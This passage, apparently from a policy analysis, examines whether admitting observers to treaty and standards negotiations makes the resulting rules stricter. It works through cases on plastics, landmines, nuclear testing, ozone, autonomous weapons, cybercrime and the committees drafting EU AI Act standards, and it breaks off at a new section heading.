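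Cordano released a revised version around the end of November. *A Gut Punch*, a statement by the American environmental group Ocean Conservancy, quotes a new article on the treaty's scope. The article excludes hydrocarbons and "[levels of]" production of plastic polymers in primary forms. If delegates keep the bracketed words, the treaty could not cap output but might still regulate other aspects of production, whereas if they delete them, the treaty would not cover production at all.

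Other parts are also weaker than campaigners wanted. The paper has no separate article on chemicals of concern, which appear only as one possible reason for acting against a product. Countries would have to limit microplastic releases only "as appropriate". The paper does contain new details of a fund to help pay for the treaty, but these are also in brackets.

KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press story of 5 December 2026, collected reactions to the chair's paper. Amy Youngman of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said it read like a wish list for the United States and Saudi Arabia. The president of an American plastics trade group called it a positive procedural step but objected to rules on chemicals. Cordano, the chair, replied that everybody had to be able to accept the final treaty.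 Delegates can still change or delete any of the paper's wording. KSL reported that they planned to discuss it the following week, while Ocean Conservancy expected the next heads-of-delegation meeting in January.

### Did closing the doors weaken the text?

Campaigners have a reasonable case that it did. Before the Nairobi meeting, Cordano circulated a list of priorities for discussion. Jacob Kean-Hammerson of Greenpeace USA said the list left out chemicals and production, but Cordano said that no topics were excluded. Five months later, Cordano's paper offered wording that would put production limits outside the treaty, although about 100 countries want those limits. Sylla told McGlone and Ogembo that governments seeking an unambitious treaty need to "kill the transparency".

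Closure could plausibly have this effect by depriving some delegations of expert advice. Alexandra Harrington, a lawyer who chairs a plastics task force at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, said that observers give developing countries legal and scientific advice they cannot afford to buy. Large countries bring their own experts. Excluding observers could therefore weaken the delegations most likely to want strict rules, even though every government has the same right to attend.

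Language adds to this imbalance. The UN Environment Programme declined for budgetary reasons to provide interpretation at the informal meetings, which Sylla said could shut out around 20 French-speaking countries. Delegates from several African countries boycotted some of the meetings over the lack of interpretation. As at Copenhagen, some governments were absent as well as the observers, so a weaker text might be due to the governments' absence rather than the observers'.

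The simplest alternative explanation is that oil producers would have demanded the same wording with observers present. They have opposed production limits openly, and a chair who needs everyone's agreement has to offer them a concession. Tracing the clause by Betsill and Corell's method would require information that only people in the room have: who asked for it, when, and whether anyone withdrew a stronger proposal once the session was closed to observers.

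Clauses that matter less to oil producers could offer a better test of whether closing negotiations weakens the text. If it does, rules on lost fishing gear should be weaker in a closed process than in an open one, whereas they should be about as strict in both if producers' opposition explains the weak wording on production. Ocean Conservancy complained that the rules on fishing gear were limited to waste management, but a fair test would compare them with a similar clause that delegates negotiated with observers present.

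The case for privacy has some support even among critics. Boljkovac accepted that confidential spaces are legitimate and sometimes essential, and noted reports of a more constructive atmosphere in Nairobi. Senegal, whose delegate is among the sharpest critics of the closed meetings, helped lead one of them in Dakar.

But negotiators closed important meetings before and during the Busan and Geneva sessions, and both sessions ended without a treaty, so closure was not sufficient for agreement. Given the selection problem, open meetings might have gone even worse, so these failures do not prove that closure was useless. They also do not show what observers would have added to the text.

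Whether privacy can help depends on why the parties disagree. The EU has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste, and the United States opposes any limit on production. If both positions are sincere, no text can satisfy both parties, with or without observers. If one party is posturing, a private meeting lets it concede without embarrassment. The failures so far would be expected if the positions are sincere, but they could also mean that neither side trusted the other enough to concede first.

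An agreement in Nairobi in March 2027 would not settle the argument over observer access either, because the talks also have a new chair and a new text, and governments have had 18 months to reconsider. Defenders of the private meetings would credit them for the agreement, and critics would say that governments had agreed only because the treaty was weak.

Boljkovac proposed a compromise that could provide better evidence. Each of the nine "major groups" of observers recognised by the UN Environment Programme would nominate one or two organisations to sit silently in the informal meetings, adding between 9 and 18 people to the room. If the talks became noticeably more rigid, the chair could stop inviting them. Comparing similar meetings with and without observers would be more informative still, although governments would probably resist choosing at random which meetings observers attend.

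Boljkovac also argued that the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals had benefited from observers' expertise and organisation. The convention's success shows that governments can conclude a demanding treaty with observers actively involved. But it initially covered only twelve chemicals, while limits on plastic production would affect a much larger industry and the oil companies that supply it.

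### Industry observers

Opening a meeting also lets in observers who want weaker rules. The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaigning legal organisation, counted 234 lobbyists for the fossil fuel and chemical industries at Geneva. It searched the UN's participant list for people whose stated affiliations linked them to these industries, so the count would miss lobbyists who registered under another affiliation and include company employees who never spoke to a delegate.

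Campaigners have used a similar method at the climate talks. In *Tracing inclusivity at UNFCCC conferences through side events and interest group dynamics*, Xie, Escher and colleagues analysed 2,347 people, about 3% of participants, whom a coalition called Kick Big Polluters Out had identified as representing fossil fuel interests at the 2023 conference in Dubai. The coalition's definition is broad. Iberdrola and Siemens Energy, which also have large renewable energy businesses, each had more than ten people on the list. A headcount cannot show whether such a company's staff were lobbying for gas or for wind power.

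Xie and colleagues found that international oil companies usually obtained badges through business NGOs based in rich countries, while state-owned companies more often obtained them through the governments of developing countries. The United Arab Emirates, which hosted the conference, nominated 7.6% of the people on the list, or nearly 180.

Excluding observers from a session therefore does not necessarily exclude industry. It keeps out campaigners and trade associations, but a state oil company's employee may be able to stay as a member of a government delegation. Some of the badges Xie and colleagues counted were "overflow" badges, which governments give to guests outside their negotiating team, so fewer people could enter closed sessions than the study counted. The study also did not track what badge holders said to delegates.

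Equal access would not give everyone equal influence either. Rietig pointed out that businesses have more to bargain with than environmental groups do, because they have money and governments need them to carry out climate agreements. A delegate can more safely ignore a campaigner's draft than a warning from a company that would have to build a new plant.

One response is to admit only some observers. The WHO's tobacco control treaty distinguishes organisations that serve the public interest from those with a vested interest in tobacco. Boljkovac suggested a similar approach for plastics and wrote that earlier suggestions of this kind had received no substantive response. The distinction would be harder to make for plastics, because packaging firms, recyclers and supermarkets all have money at stake, but some of them could gain from stricter rules. A rule for observers would also not cover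 company employees on government delegations.

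## Case studies of weapons, ozone and cybercrime agreements

Governments negotiated the plastics text in closed sessions, and there is no version written with observers in the room to compare it with. Landmines come closer to a fair comparison because governments negotiated over them twice in two years, first in a forum that kept campaigners out of the drafting sessions and then in one that gave them a seat.

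### Two landmine agreements

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike civilians indiscriminately. One protocol covers landmines, and the parties met in Vienna and Geneva between September 1995 and May 1996 to revise it. NGOs could not attend the meetings where government experts prepared the proposals. At the conference, they could watch and address the plenary but not enter the working sessions where delegates drafted the text. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in the laws of war, had better access and advised the experts.

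In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines. Austria wrote a draft, and governments settled the final text in Oslo in September 1997. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of NGOs, had official observer status in Oslo, which let it attend and speak in both the plenary and the formal working sessions, and suggest wording. Some bargaining still happened outside these sessions. Late in the conference, for example, President Clinton telephoned the Canadian prime minister to seek changes.

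| | CCW mines protocol, 1996 | Ottawa Convention, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| NGO access | Plenary only | Plenary and formal working sessions, with the right to speak |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Two-thirds vote if consensus failed |
| Governments | CCW parties, including the United States, Russia and China | About 90 states, nearly all already in favour of a ban |
| Use of anti-personnel mines | Legal, with limits | Banned |
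| Stockpiles | Legal, except for banned types | Destruction within four years |
| Clearance | After hostilities, with no fixed deadline | Within ten years, with extensions |

The 1996 limits left armies considerable freedom. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to self-destruct, with at most 10% left after 30 days and at most 0.1% still working after 120 days. An army that scattered 10,000 mines could therefore leave 1,000 intact after a month and ten working after four months. Governments could also delay this requirement for nine years.

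The Ottawa text is stricter, but observer access was only one of the differences between the two forums. Suppose seven of ten states would accept a ban, and the other three would accept only a rule that mines must be detectable. If all ten have to agree, they will settle on the detectability rule. If the seven meet alone, they will agree on a ban without any government changing its mind or any observer speaking.

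In October 1995 the CCW conference also banned laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The same governments negotiated under the same consensus rule and the same limits on NGOs as they did for mines, which they only regulated, so access cannot explain the difference. Hardly any army had such lasers, so governments gave up little by banning them, whereas dozens of armies relied on mines.

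Campaigners helped bring together the willing states that met in Oslo, and they did much of this work while shut out of the drafting. During the CCW review they lobbied in the corridors, published lists of governments that favoured a ban and arranged separate meetings for them. By May 1996 about 40 governments had declared their support.

There is less evidence that campaigners had an effect inside the Oslo sessions. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and a definition that would let it keep some mixed systems of mines. Campaigners opposed all three requests, and the conference rejected them. But most delegations had already endorsed a ban and the United States had no veto, so the conference might well have rejected the requests without the campaign. The clause on helping mine victims is easier to connect to the campaign, because landmine survivors in the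 coalition pressed for it and the 1996 protocol had no similar clause.

The largest military powers also stayed out of the stricter treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have not joined the Ottawa Convention, although all five accepted the weaker protocol. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving.

### Scientists and the nuclear test ban

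The campaigners in Oslo wanted a particular result. In talks on banning nuclear tests, governments gave scientists the narrower job of working out what a monitoring network could detect.

In July and August 1958, experts from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva. Their governments had chosen them, so they were not independent, but they did not negotiate the treaty. Diplomats began doing that in October. The experts agreed that 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships could detect underground explosions of five kilotons or more, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and distinguish them from most earthquakes. They estimated that each year 20 to 100 earthquakes of that size could still be mistaken for explosions and might require an on-site inspection.

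The agreement soon broke down. American underground tests that October suggested that the experts had overestimated the seismic signal from an explosion of a given size, and that their network could reliably identify only explosions above about 20 kilotons. Other scientists calculated that a cheating government could muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity. When American, British and Soviet experts met again in late 1959, they could not agree on the evidence.

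Diplomats also disagreed over how many inspections to allow. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three a year on its territory, and the United States wanted seven. If 50 events a year were ambiguous and inspectors chose among them at random, seven inspections would give a 14% chance of visiting the site of any one secret test, and three would give a 6% chance. Seismologists could calculate these chances, but governments had to decide how much risk to accept. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

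Governments tried a different arrangement in 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts on seismic monitoring. Its members, again government appointees, were to design a system for sharing seismic data, but their terms of reference did not allow them to judge whether it would be good enough to verify a treaty. They tested their designs in large international exercises in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995.

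Diplomats negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996 could therefore draw on a working prototype. The treaty's network of 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send it on request, came from the group's work. The scientists made it harder for a government to argue that nobody could monitor a strict ban, though they did not choose how strict the ban would be.

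The Conference on Disarmament kept NGOs out of the committee that negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, yet the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Closed sessions evidently do not always lead to weak texts. The treaty has not entered into force, because all 44 states named in it must ratify it first and several have refused.

Independent scientists also contributed from outside the talks. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Seismologists from US universities helped run them. The project showed negotiators that Soviet authorities would allow foreign instruments so close to a test site, which many had doubted.

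### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol has given experts a more permanent role. The original 1987 agreement required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It also required the parties to review their controls at least every four years from 1990, and to convene expert panels before each review. Separate panels now cover the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics.

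Governments nominate many of the panel members, but the members serve as individuals, without instructions. The technology panel has drawn heavily on engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals. Members present their findings at the parties' meetings and answer delegates' questions, sometimes in contact groups. This brings them closer to the negotiations than an outside adviser, but only the delegates bargain and decide on the controls.

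The first assessments, in 1989, helped to show why a 50% cut would fail. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the amount there depends on past emissions as well as current ones. Suppose the atmosphere holds 2,000 units of a CFC and loses 1% of it, or 20 units, each year. If factories cut emissions from 100 units a year to 50, the total will still grow by 30 units a year. Emissions would have to fall by 80% just to keep the total level. Estimates at the time put the cut needed for one common CFC at about 85%.

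In London in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. These amendments made the ozone regime the model of a deep agreement in Böhmelt and Betzold's data. The technology panel helped by reporting which uses already had substitutes, so delegates who called a use indispensable had to answer engineers from the same industry. After the phase-out, the panel also reviewed governments' requests for exemptions, such as those for CFCs in asthma inhalers.

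Other pressures also favored a phase-out of CFCs. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and soon linked it to CFCs, and in 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making them. Companies with substitutes to sell could gain from a ban. General alarm and commercial interest might have produced a phase-out without any panel, but they explain less well why the parties in London also added methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, two chemicals that few voters had heard of. According to the assessments, chlorine levels would stay too high if governments left those chemicals out.

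### Autonomous weapons

The parties to the CCW have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They still decide by consensus, and they have repeatedly argued over observers.

In 2022, after Russia had blocked procedural decisions for two days, the chair of the CCW's expert group moved a session into an informal format, and the webcast and recording stopped. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, had asked for the streaming to continue. The chair agreed, but Russia blocked the request. Portugal objected to the exclusion of civil society, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

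Russia proposed general limits on NGO participation in November 2024. Under its proposal, NGOs could attend official plenary meetings and submit papers, but each could speak only once, after governments had finished their discussion, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner" (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*). The parties held that whole annual meeting in informal mode. A year later they cut the meeting from three days to one, and Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, timed it at 31 minutes. In Australia's *Working paper* (2025), fifty states defended observers' full participation.

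Observers did have some access to the expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who took them through his latest draft in an online consultation in January 2026. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reported that some observers wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be obligations instead of recommendations. Some also objected to a clause that let states acquire prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair replied that the clause came from the treaty on cluster munitions, and a participant pointed out that the draft had left out that treaty's reporting duties. Supporters of access have this kind of detailed correction in mind. But the chair met governments and observers separately, so observers could not answer the governments that wanted the clause.

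Private talks seem to have helped in March 2026. In an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the French delegate praises the spirit of compromise the night before, and the Austrian delegate reports a breakthrough that morning. Pakistan's delegate described a less successful case from 2023, when the chair asked tired delegates at one or two in the morning whether they could live with each passage, and they ended up deleting almost everything.

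By September 2026 more than 70 states supported the group's draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report that month. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress but was a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

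The review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. Two smaller CCW meetings had collapsed the week before because Russia wanted to limit observers to one speaking slot at the end of the day and let any party stop it if they thought a speaker was being political. The main target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and has used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). Russia then blocked the agenda on the conference's opening day, Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

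Seven states had proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces what happened to the wording. The article appeared in Løvold's newsletter for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Operative parts in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
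| Friday afternoon, closed meeting | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The expert group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

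The wording lost much of its force in a closed meeting, but closure may not have been the cause. Russia and the United States had opposed binding rules well before the conference, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) noted that any one country could block a deal under the consensus rule. The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. As at Copenhagen, observers probably could not have changed those instructions so late. Løvold's account also suggests the meeting was not very private, since he could publish successive drafts the same day.

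Observer rights had a drawback in these talks because they gave Russia something to block. Russia would probably have found another reason to obstruct the talks, as it did in 2022, when it complained of discriminatory barriers to its own participation. Governments' views on observer access also did not match their views on how strict the rules should be. The United States opposed a binding mandate but objected to Russia's limits on observers.

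Some humanitarian groups now want to repeat the Ottawa process. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway and other governments to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW. That could produce a stricter treaty, but the states developing the most advanced autonomous weapons might not join it.

### The cybercrime convention

The UN convention against cybercrime is hard to reconcile with the expectation that observer access produces strong protections. A committee of governments negotiated it from 2022 to 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. Human rights groups, technology companies and academics could register for the formal sessions, make statements after governments had spoken, and submit text. The chair also consulted them between sessions.

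Delegates negotiated many of the hardest clauses, including those on the treaty's scope, the list of crimes and the human rights safeguards, in informal consultations that these stakeholders could not attend. They did the same with smaller matters. In a session summarised by Digital Watch, which reports on internet policy, delegates provisionally agreed a paragraph on settling disputes but left the article on entry into force to informal consultations.

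The final text is narrower than some early proposals. Russia and others wanted a long list of offences, including some based on what people say online, but the convention has eleven, most of them familiar computer crimes or sexual offences against children. Stakeholders argued hard for a short list, but so did many Western governments, so it is difficult to tell how much difference the stakeholders made. They had a clearer interest in the treatment of security researchers, who break into systems to find flaws before criminals do. The convention acknowledges these researchers' contribution but leaves governments free to decide whether to protect them from prosecution.

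Critics say the safeguards are too weak for the powers they are meant to limit. Governments can ask each other for electronic evidence about any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if no computer was involved. Many of the protections depend on each country's own law, so they are weakest in countries where the law allows abuse.

"Stringency" is a confusing measure for this treaty. A stronger duty to hand over data makes the agreement stricter for governments, but the stakeholders wanted that duty limited. A researcher who scored only the depth of cooperation could therefore count the stakeholders' defeat as a success for strict rules.

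The safeguards did survive a direct challenge. On the last day of the committee's work, Iran asked for a vote on deleting a clause against using the convention to suppress human rights. The proposal lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. The committee could decide by a two-thirds majority, so no single government could veto the clause, as one might have done under the CCW's rules.

Because stakeholders were absent from the informal consultations, the convention provides little evidence of what they could have achieved there. It does show that formal access alone may achieve little. Companies and human rights groups, which often lobby in opposite directions, agreed on much of what they wanted, but the safeguards still fell well short of their demands.

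### Why technical panels leave a clearer record

The expert bodies on test monitoring and ozone have a clearer record than the observers in these cases, partly because their influence is easier to trace. A panel publishes a dated report, and a researcher can check whether its station network or its list of chemicals later appears in the treaty. Betsill and Corell's method depends on this kind of evidence, but a campaigner's remark in a corridor rarely leaves any. Observers may have had more influence than anyone can now document.

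The panels also had questions that evidence could answer, such as whether a monitoring network can tell a five-kiloton explosion from an earthquake. The right number of inspections, by contrast, is partly a political choice. Even questions that evidence can answer need to be reassessed. New data undermined the 1958 experts' answer within months, whereas the ozone panels report every few years and can correct their earlier findings.

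The experts' independence seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Governments appointed the test-ban experts, and many of the ozone engineers worked for affected companies. Delegates on opposing sides could accept the results partly because their own experts had taken part. Their participation makes agreement easier, but it could also keep out findings that every government would prefer to ignore. A group like the Natural Resources Defense Council is useful for raising those findings.

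A panel cannot make governments willing to agree. The parties in London were already moving towards a phase-out when they used the ozone assessments, and some governments have still not ratified the test ban despite decades of work on seismic monitoring.

The autonomous weapons talks have never had a comparable body. Their "governmental experts" are delegations that negotiate legal wording by consensus, although their mandate also asks them to bring in legal, military and technological expertise (United Nations, 2025). The International AI Safety Report gives governments a broad scientific assessment of AI, but it does not answer a treaty negotiator's specific questions, such as whether an inspector could tell after an attack if a person or a machine had chosen the target. Governments could put that question to a technical panel before they draft in 2027 and 2028, even if they kept every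 informal session closed.

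## Observers on standards committees, including those writing AI standards

The ozone and seismic panels advised negotiators, who then decided what to require. On a committee that writes technical standards, the same people assess the evidence and draft the rule. A standard sets out how to design, test or manage something, such as a plug, a toy or an AI system. Most standards are voluntary, but a government can give one legal weight by accepting that a company that follows it has evidence of obeying the law.

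### How a committee negotiates a standard

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and of its European counterparts, are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Each body runs a "mirror committee", where companies, academics and other members, who usually pay a fee to join, agree on a national position. It also nominates experts to the working groups that write the drafts. These experts speak for themselves or their employers, and a convenor decides when they have reached consensus.

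Comments on a draft usually go on a standard form. Each entry identifies a clause, explains the objection and proposes new wording, and the working group notes whether it accepted the change. A European standard then normally goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. Finally, the national bodies hold a formal vote.

Liaison organisations, such as consumer groups and trade associations, can attend meetings, comment and suggest text, but they cannot vote. In treaty talks, they would be called observers with active access. An NGO can also join its country's mirror committee, which is a little like joining a government's delegation. It can then influence its country's vote, but only by persuading the committee's other members.

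Comment forms record who proposed a sentence and what the committee did with it, so they should make influence easier to trace than in treaty talks, but committees rarely publish them.

### Why the details matter under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, policing or hiring, but leaves much of the detail to standards. For example, providers must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an "acceptable" level, but the Act does not define "acceptable".

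The European Commission asks the standards bodies to fill such gaps with harmonised standards. It reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If a company then follows the standard, the authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

The standard can therefore determine how strict the law is in practice. Suppose the law requires a hiring tool to be fair, and the tool wrongly rejects 4% of qualified men and 16% of qualified women. One possible standard requires the company to measure and record this gap. Another limits the gap to five percentage points. With its 12-point gap, the tool could pass under the first standard but would fail under the second.

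Single words matter too. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company can ignore a recommendation and still claim to follow the standard.

### An environmental group in the aviation committee

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets environmental standards for aircraft. Its Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection does the technical work and makes recommendations to the ICAO Council, which adopts the standards. The committee's members are experts nominated by about two dozen governments. Airlines, airports and aircraft manufacturers have observers there, and so does the International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation, a group of environmental NGOs.

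The coalition can attend the committee's main meetings, held every three years, and join the working groups that meet in between. It can speak and submit papers but has no part in the final decision. In return it must keep the committee's papers and discussions confidential. The press and public cannot attend.

In February 2016 the committee agreed on the first carbon dioxide standard for aircraft. The standard measures the fuel an aircraft burns per kilometre while cruising, adjusted for the size of its cabin, and allows heavier aircraft to burn more. Members chose from ten levels of strictness. The environmental coalition wanted a level near the top, and it wanted the standard to cover models already in production as well as new designs, because airlines would keep buying those models for years.

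It got the wider coverage, since the standard applies to new designs from 2020 and to all new aircraft from 2028. It was less successful on strictness. The committee chose a level in the upper half of the range for large new designs, but weaker ones for smaller aircraft and existing models.

The standard ranked high on the committee's scale, but it was not deep. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation that did much of the coalition's technical work, estimated that the standard would require new aircraft in 2028 to burn 4% less fuel on average than those delivered in 2015. It expected market forces alone to cut fuel burn by more than 10%. On those figures, the standard's average depth is zero, because manufacturers would have exceeded its requirement anyway. The US Environmental Protection Agency also expected no further cut in emissions when it adopted the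 standard in 2021.

A rule can affect the least efficient models even when the average doesn't show it. In 2024 Boeing won an exemption from the US Congress so that it could keep selling its 767 freighter in the United States after the 2028 deadline. Boeing would not have needed an exemption from a rule that had no effect. The deadline belongs to the part of the rule that covers existing models, which the environmental coalition had wanted the rule to cover.

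The wider coverage might have come from American pressure rather than from the coalition, since the United States reportedly favoured a stricter standard than European governments did. This is hard to check because confidentiality prevents the coalition from publishing the papers that would show what it proposed and who took it up.

As bargaining theory predicts, the coalition's promise of confidentiality reduced its leverage but still let it give advice. It could publish its own analysis of public data, but it could not report which governments had argued for a weaker limit. Although the coalition could speak in every working group, its advice did not produce a standard that went beyond the expected trend. The standard might have been weaker without that advice.

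### Industry observers at Codex

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up in 1963, writes international standards for food, including limits on additives and pesticide residues. Its standards are voluntary, but since 1995 a country's food safety measure has been presumed lawful under WTO rules if it conforms to Codex standards. A country with stricter rules may have to justify them scientifically if another WTO member complains.

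More than 200 organisations have observer status at Codex. They can send written comments on drafts and speak in meetings, generally after governments, but cannot vote. Codex is much more open than the aviation committee, since the public can attend its sessions and read its working papers. Many of its observers are trade associations for producers of food, drinks, pesticides or veterinary drugs. Consumer organisations have the same rights, but there are far fewer of them.

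Observer lists understate industry's presence because they leave out industry representatives who attend on government delegations, as many do at the climate talks. In an old count of the people at Codex meetings between 1989 and 1991, campaigners found that about a quarter came from industry, many of them on government delegations, and about 1% came from public interest groups.

In 2012 Codex members voted on residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. A scientific committee had found that meat with low residues was safe. The EU and China, which did not allow the drug, opposed any limit, and so did Consumers International, an observer. The limits passed by 69 votes to 67. If one government had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been tied and the proposal would have failed. An observer could therefore have decided the result by changing one delegation's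 mind, though nobody has shown that this happened.

Whether a Codex limit on ractopamine counts as strict depends on a country's existing rules. The limit is stricter than nothing for a country with no rule, but it is a threat to a country that bans the drug, because an exporter can cite it as evidence that the ban is unjustified. Consumer groups therefore had reason to prefer no standard. Harmonised standards in the EU pose a similar problem, because a weak one gives companies a presumption of conformity that they would not have if the committee had failed to agree.

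### Who writes Europe's AI standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) is responsible for the work. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that JTC 21 had more than 300 experts from 24 countries in May 2025, with over 1,000 more people in national mirror committees.

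CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the members of their AI standards committee, and participants may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles or whom others described as involved. It added a few more from conference pages and similar sources, for a total of 143 people.

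| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline claim was that companies and consultancies made up 55% of the committee. The European Commission gave a different breakdown in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

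The two results could describe much the same committee. If all 29 people in the last row of the table were public officials or independent experts, the non-business share would be 45%. It could easily pass half if some of the 24 consultants also called themselves independent, and counting all of them as non-business would bring it to 62%. The dispute therefore depends largely on how to count consultants, who do not have to disclose their clients.

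Both counts have weaknesses. Consultants have more to gain than civil servants from advertising their committee work on LinkedIn, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume that self-reporting was biased. It also identified fewer than half of the 300 or so experts. The questionnaire was voluntary, and the Commission gave no response rate. A year earlier, the Commission had acknowledged in written answers to the campaign group that industry was still the majority.

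The membership of the national bodies may matter more, because those bodies vote. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society made up 4% of the French mirror committee and two of the 89 people on the British one. More than half of the Dutch committee came from industry. A multinational can join the committee in every country where it has an office. One expert described seeing people from seven countries support the same view and then realising they all had the same manager.

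Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position the mirror committee agreed on, but can influence that position beforehand and choose how firmly to defend it.

The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. Those companies also have an interest in the outcome, as companies did in the shipping and aviation treaties that Durkee studied.

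### The funded organisations and the cost of taking part

EU law requires the standards bodies to encourage wider participation, and the Commission funds four organisations to represent groups that would otherwise struggle to attend. All four have people following JTC 21, but none can vote.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year, all standards work | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
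| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness; active in several working groups |

The last column, which summarises the European Commission's account, shows that organisations can use the same right differently. ECOS can attend as freely as ANEC, but it has many other standards to follow and takes little part in the technical discussions on AI. A study that measured only formal access would miss this difference. Vikberg's finding that observers do better when they can speak may understate how much speaking helps, since some observers with the right to speak may have nobody free to use it.

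Money is part of the problem, because the grants cover work on all kinds of products and experts often pay for their own travel and hotels. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that combining colleagues' feedback and taking part in meetings was a full-time job. The Commission's evaluation found that EU grants mostly offset the funded organisations' costs, although the organisations still struggled with the length of the process.

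Time and knowledge of procedure can be harder to buy. A member of another non-profit said it had taken nine months to get access to the documents. Some company experts have been writing standards for two decades and know the rules by heart. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the text. A campaigner could therefore attend every meeting and still have little influence if the writers have already agreed on a draft.

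Influence over the first draft is especially valuable. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, said that drafting often begins with an open call for contributions. A company can submit its internal policy, and if the group builds on that text, the company will find it easier to comply with the standard. An NGO without a ready-made policy has to ask for changes one clause at a time.

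An NGO can provide the starting text for a standard. In 2021, the engineering association IEEE published a standard on digital services for children based on principles from the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group. The standard covers online services in general and gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, but 5Rights now also takes part in JTC 21.

Much of the material for European standards also comes from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to international ones. The funded organisations have no automatic right to attend the international committee. Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that joining that committee as well would require twice the resources.

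### The dispute over risk

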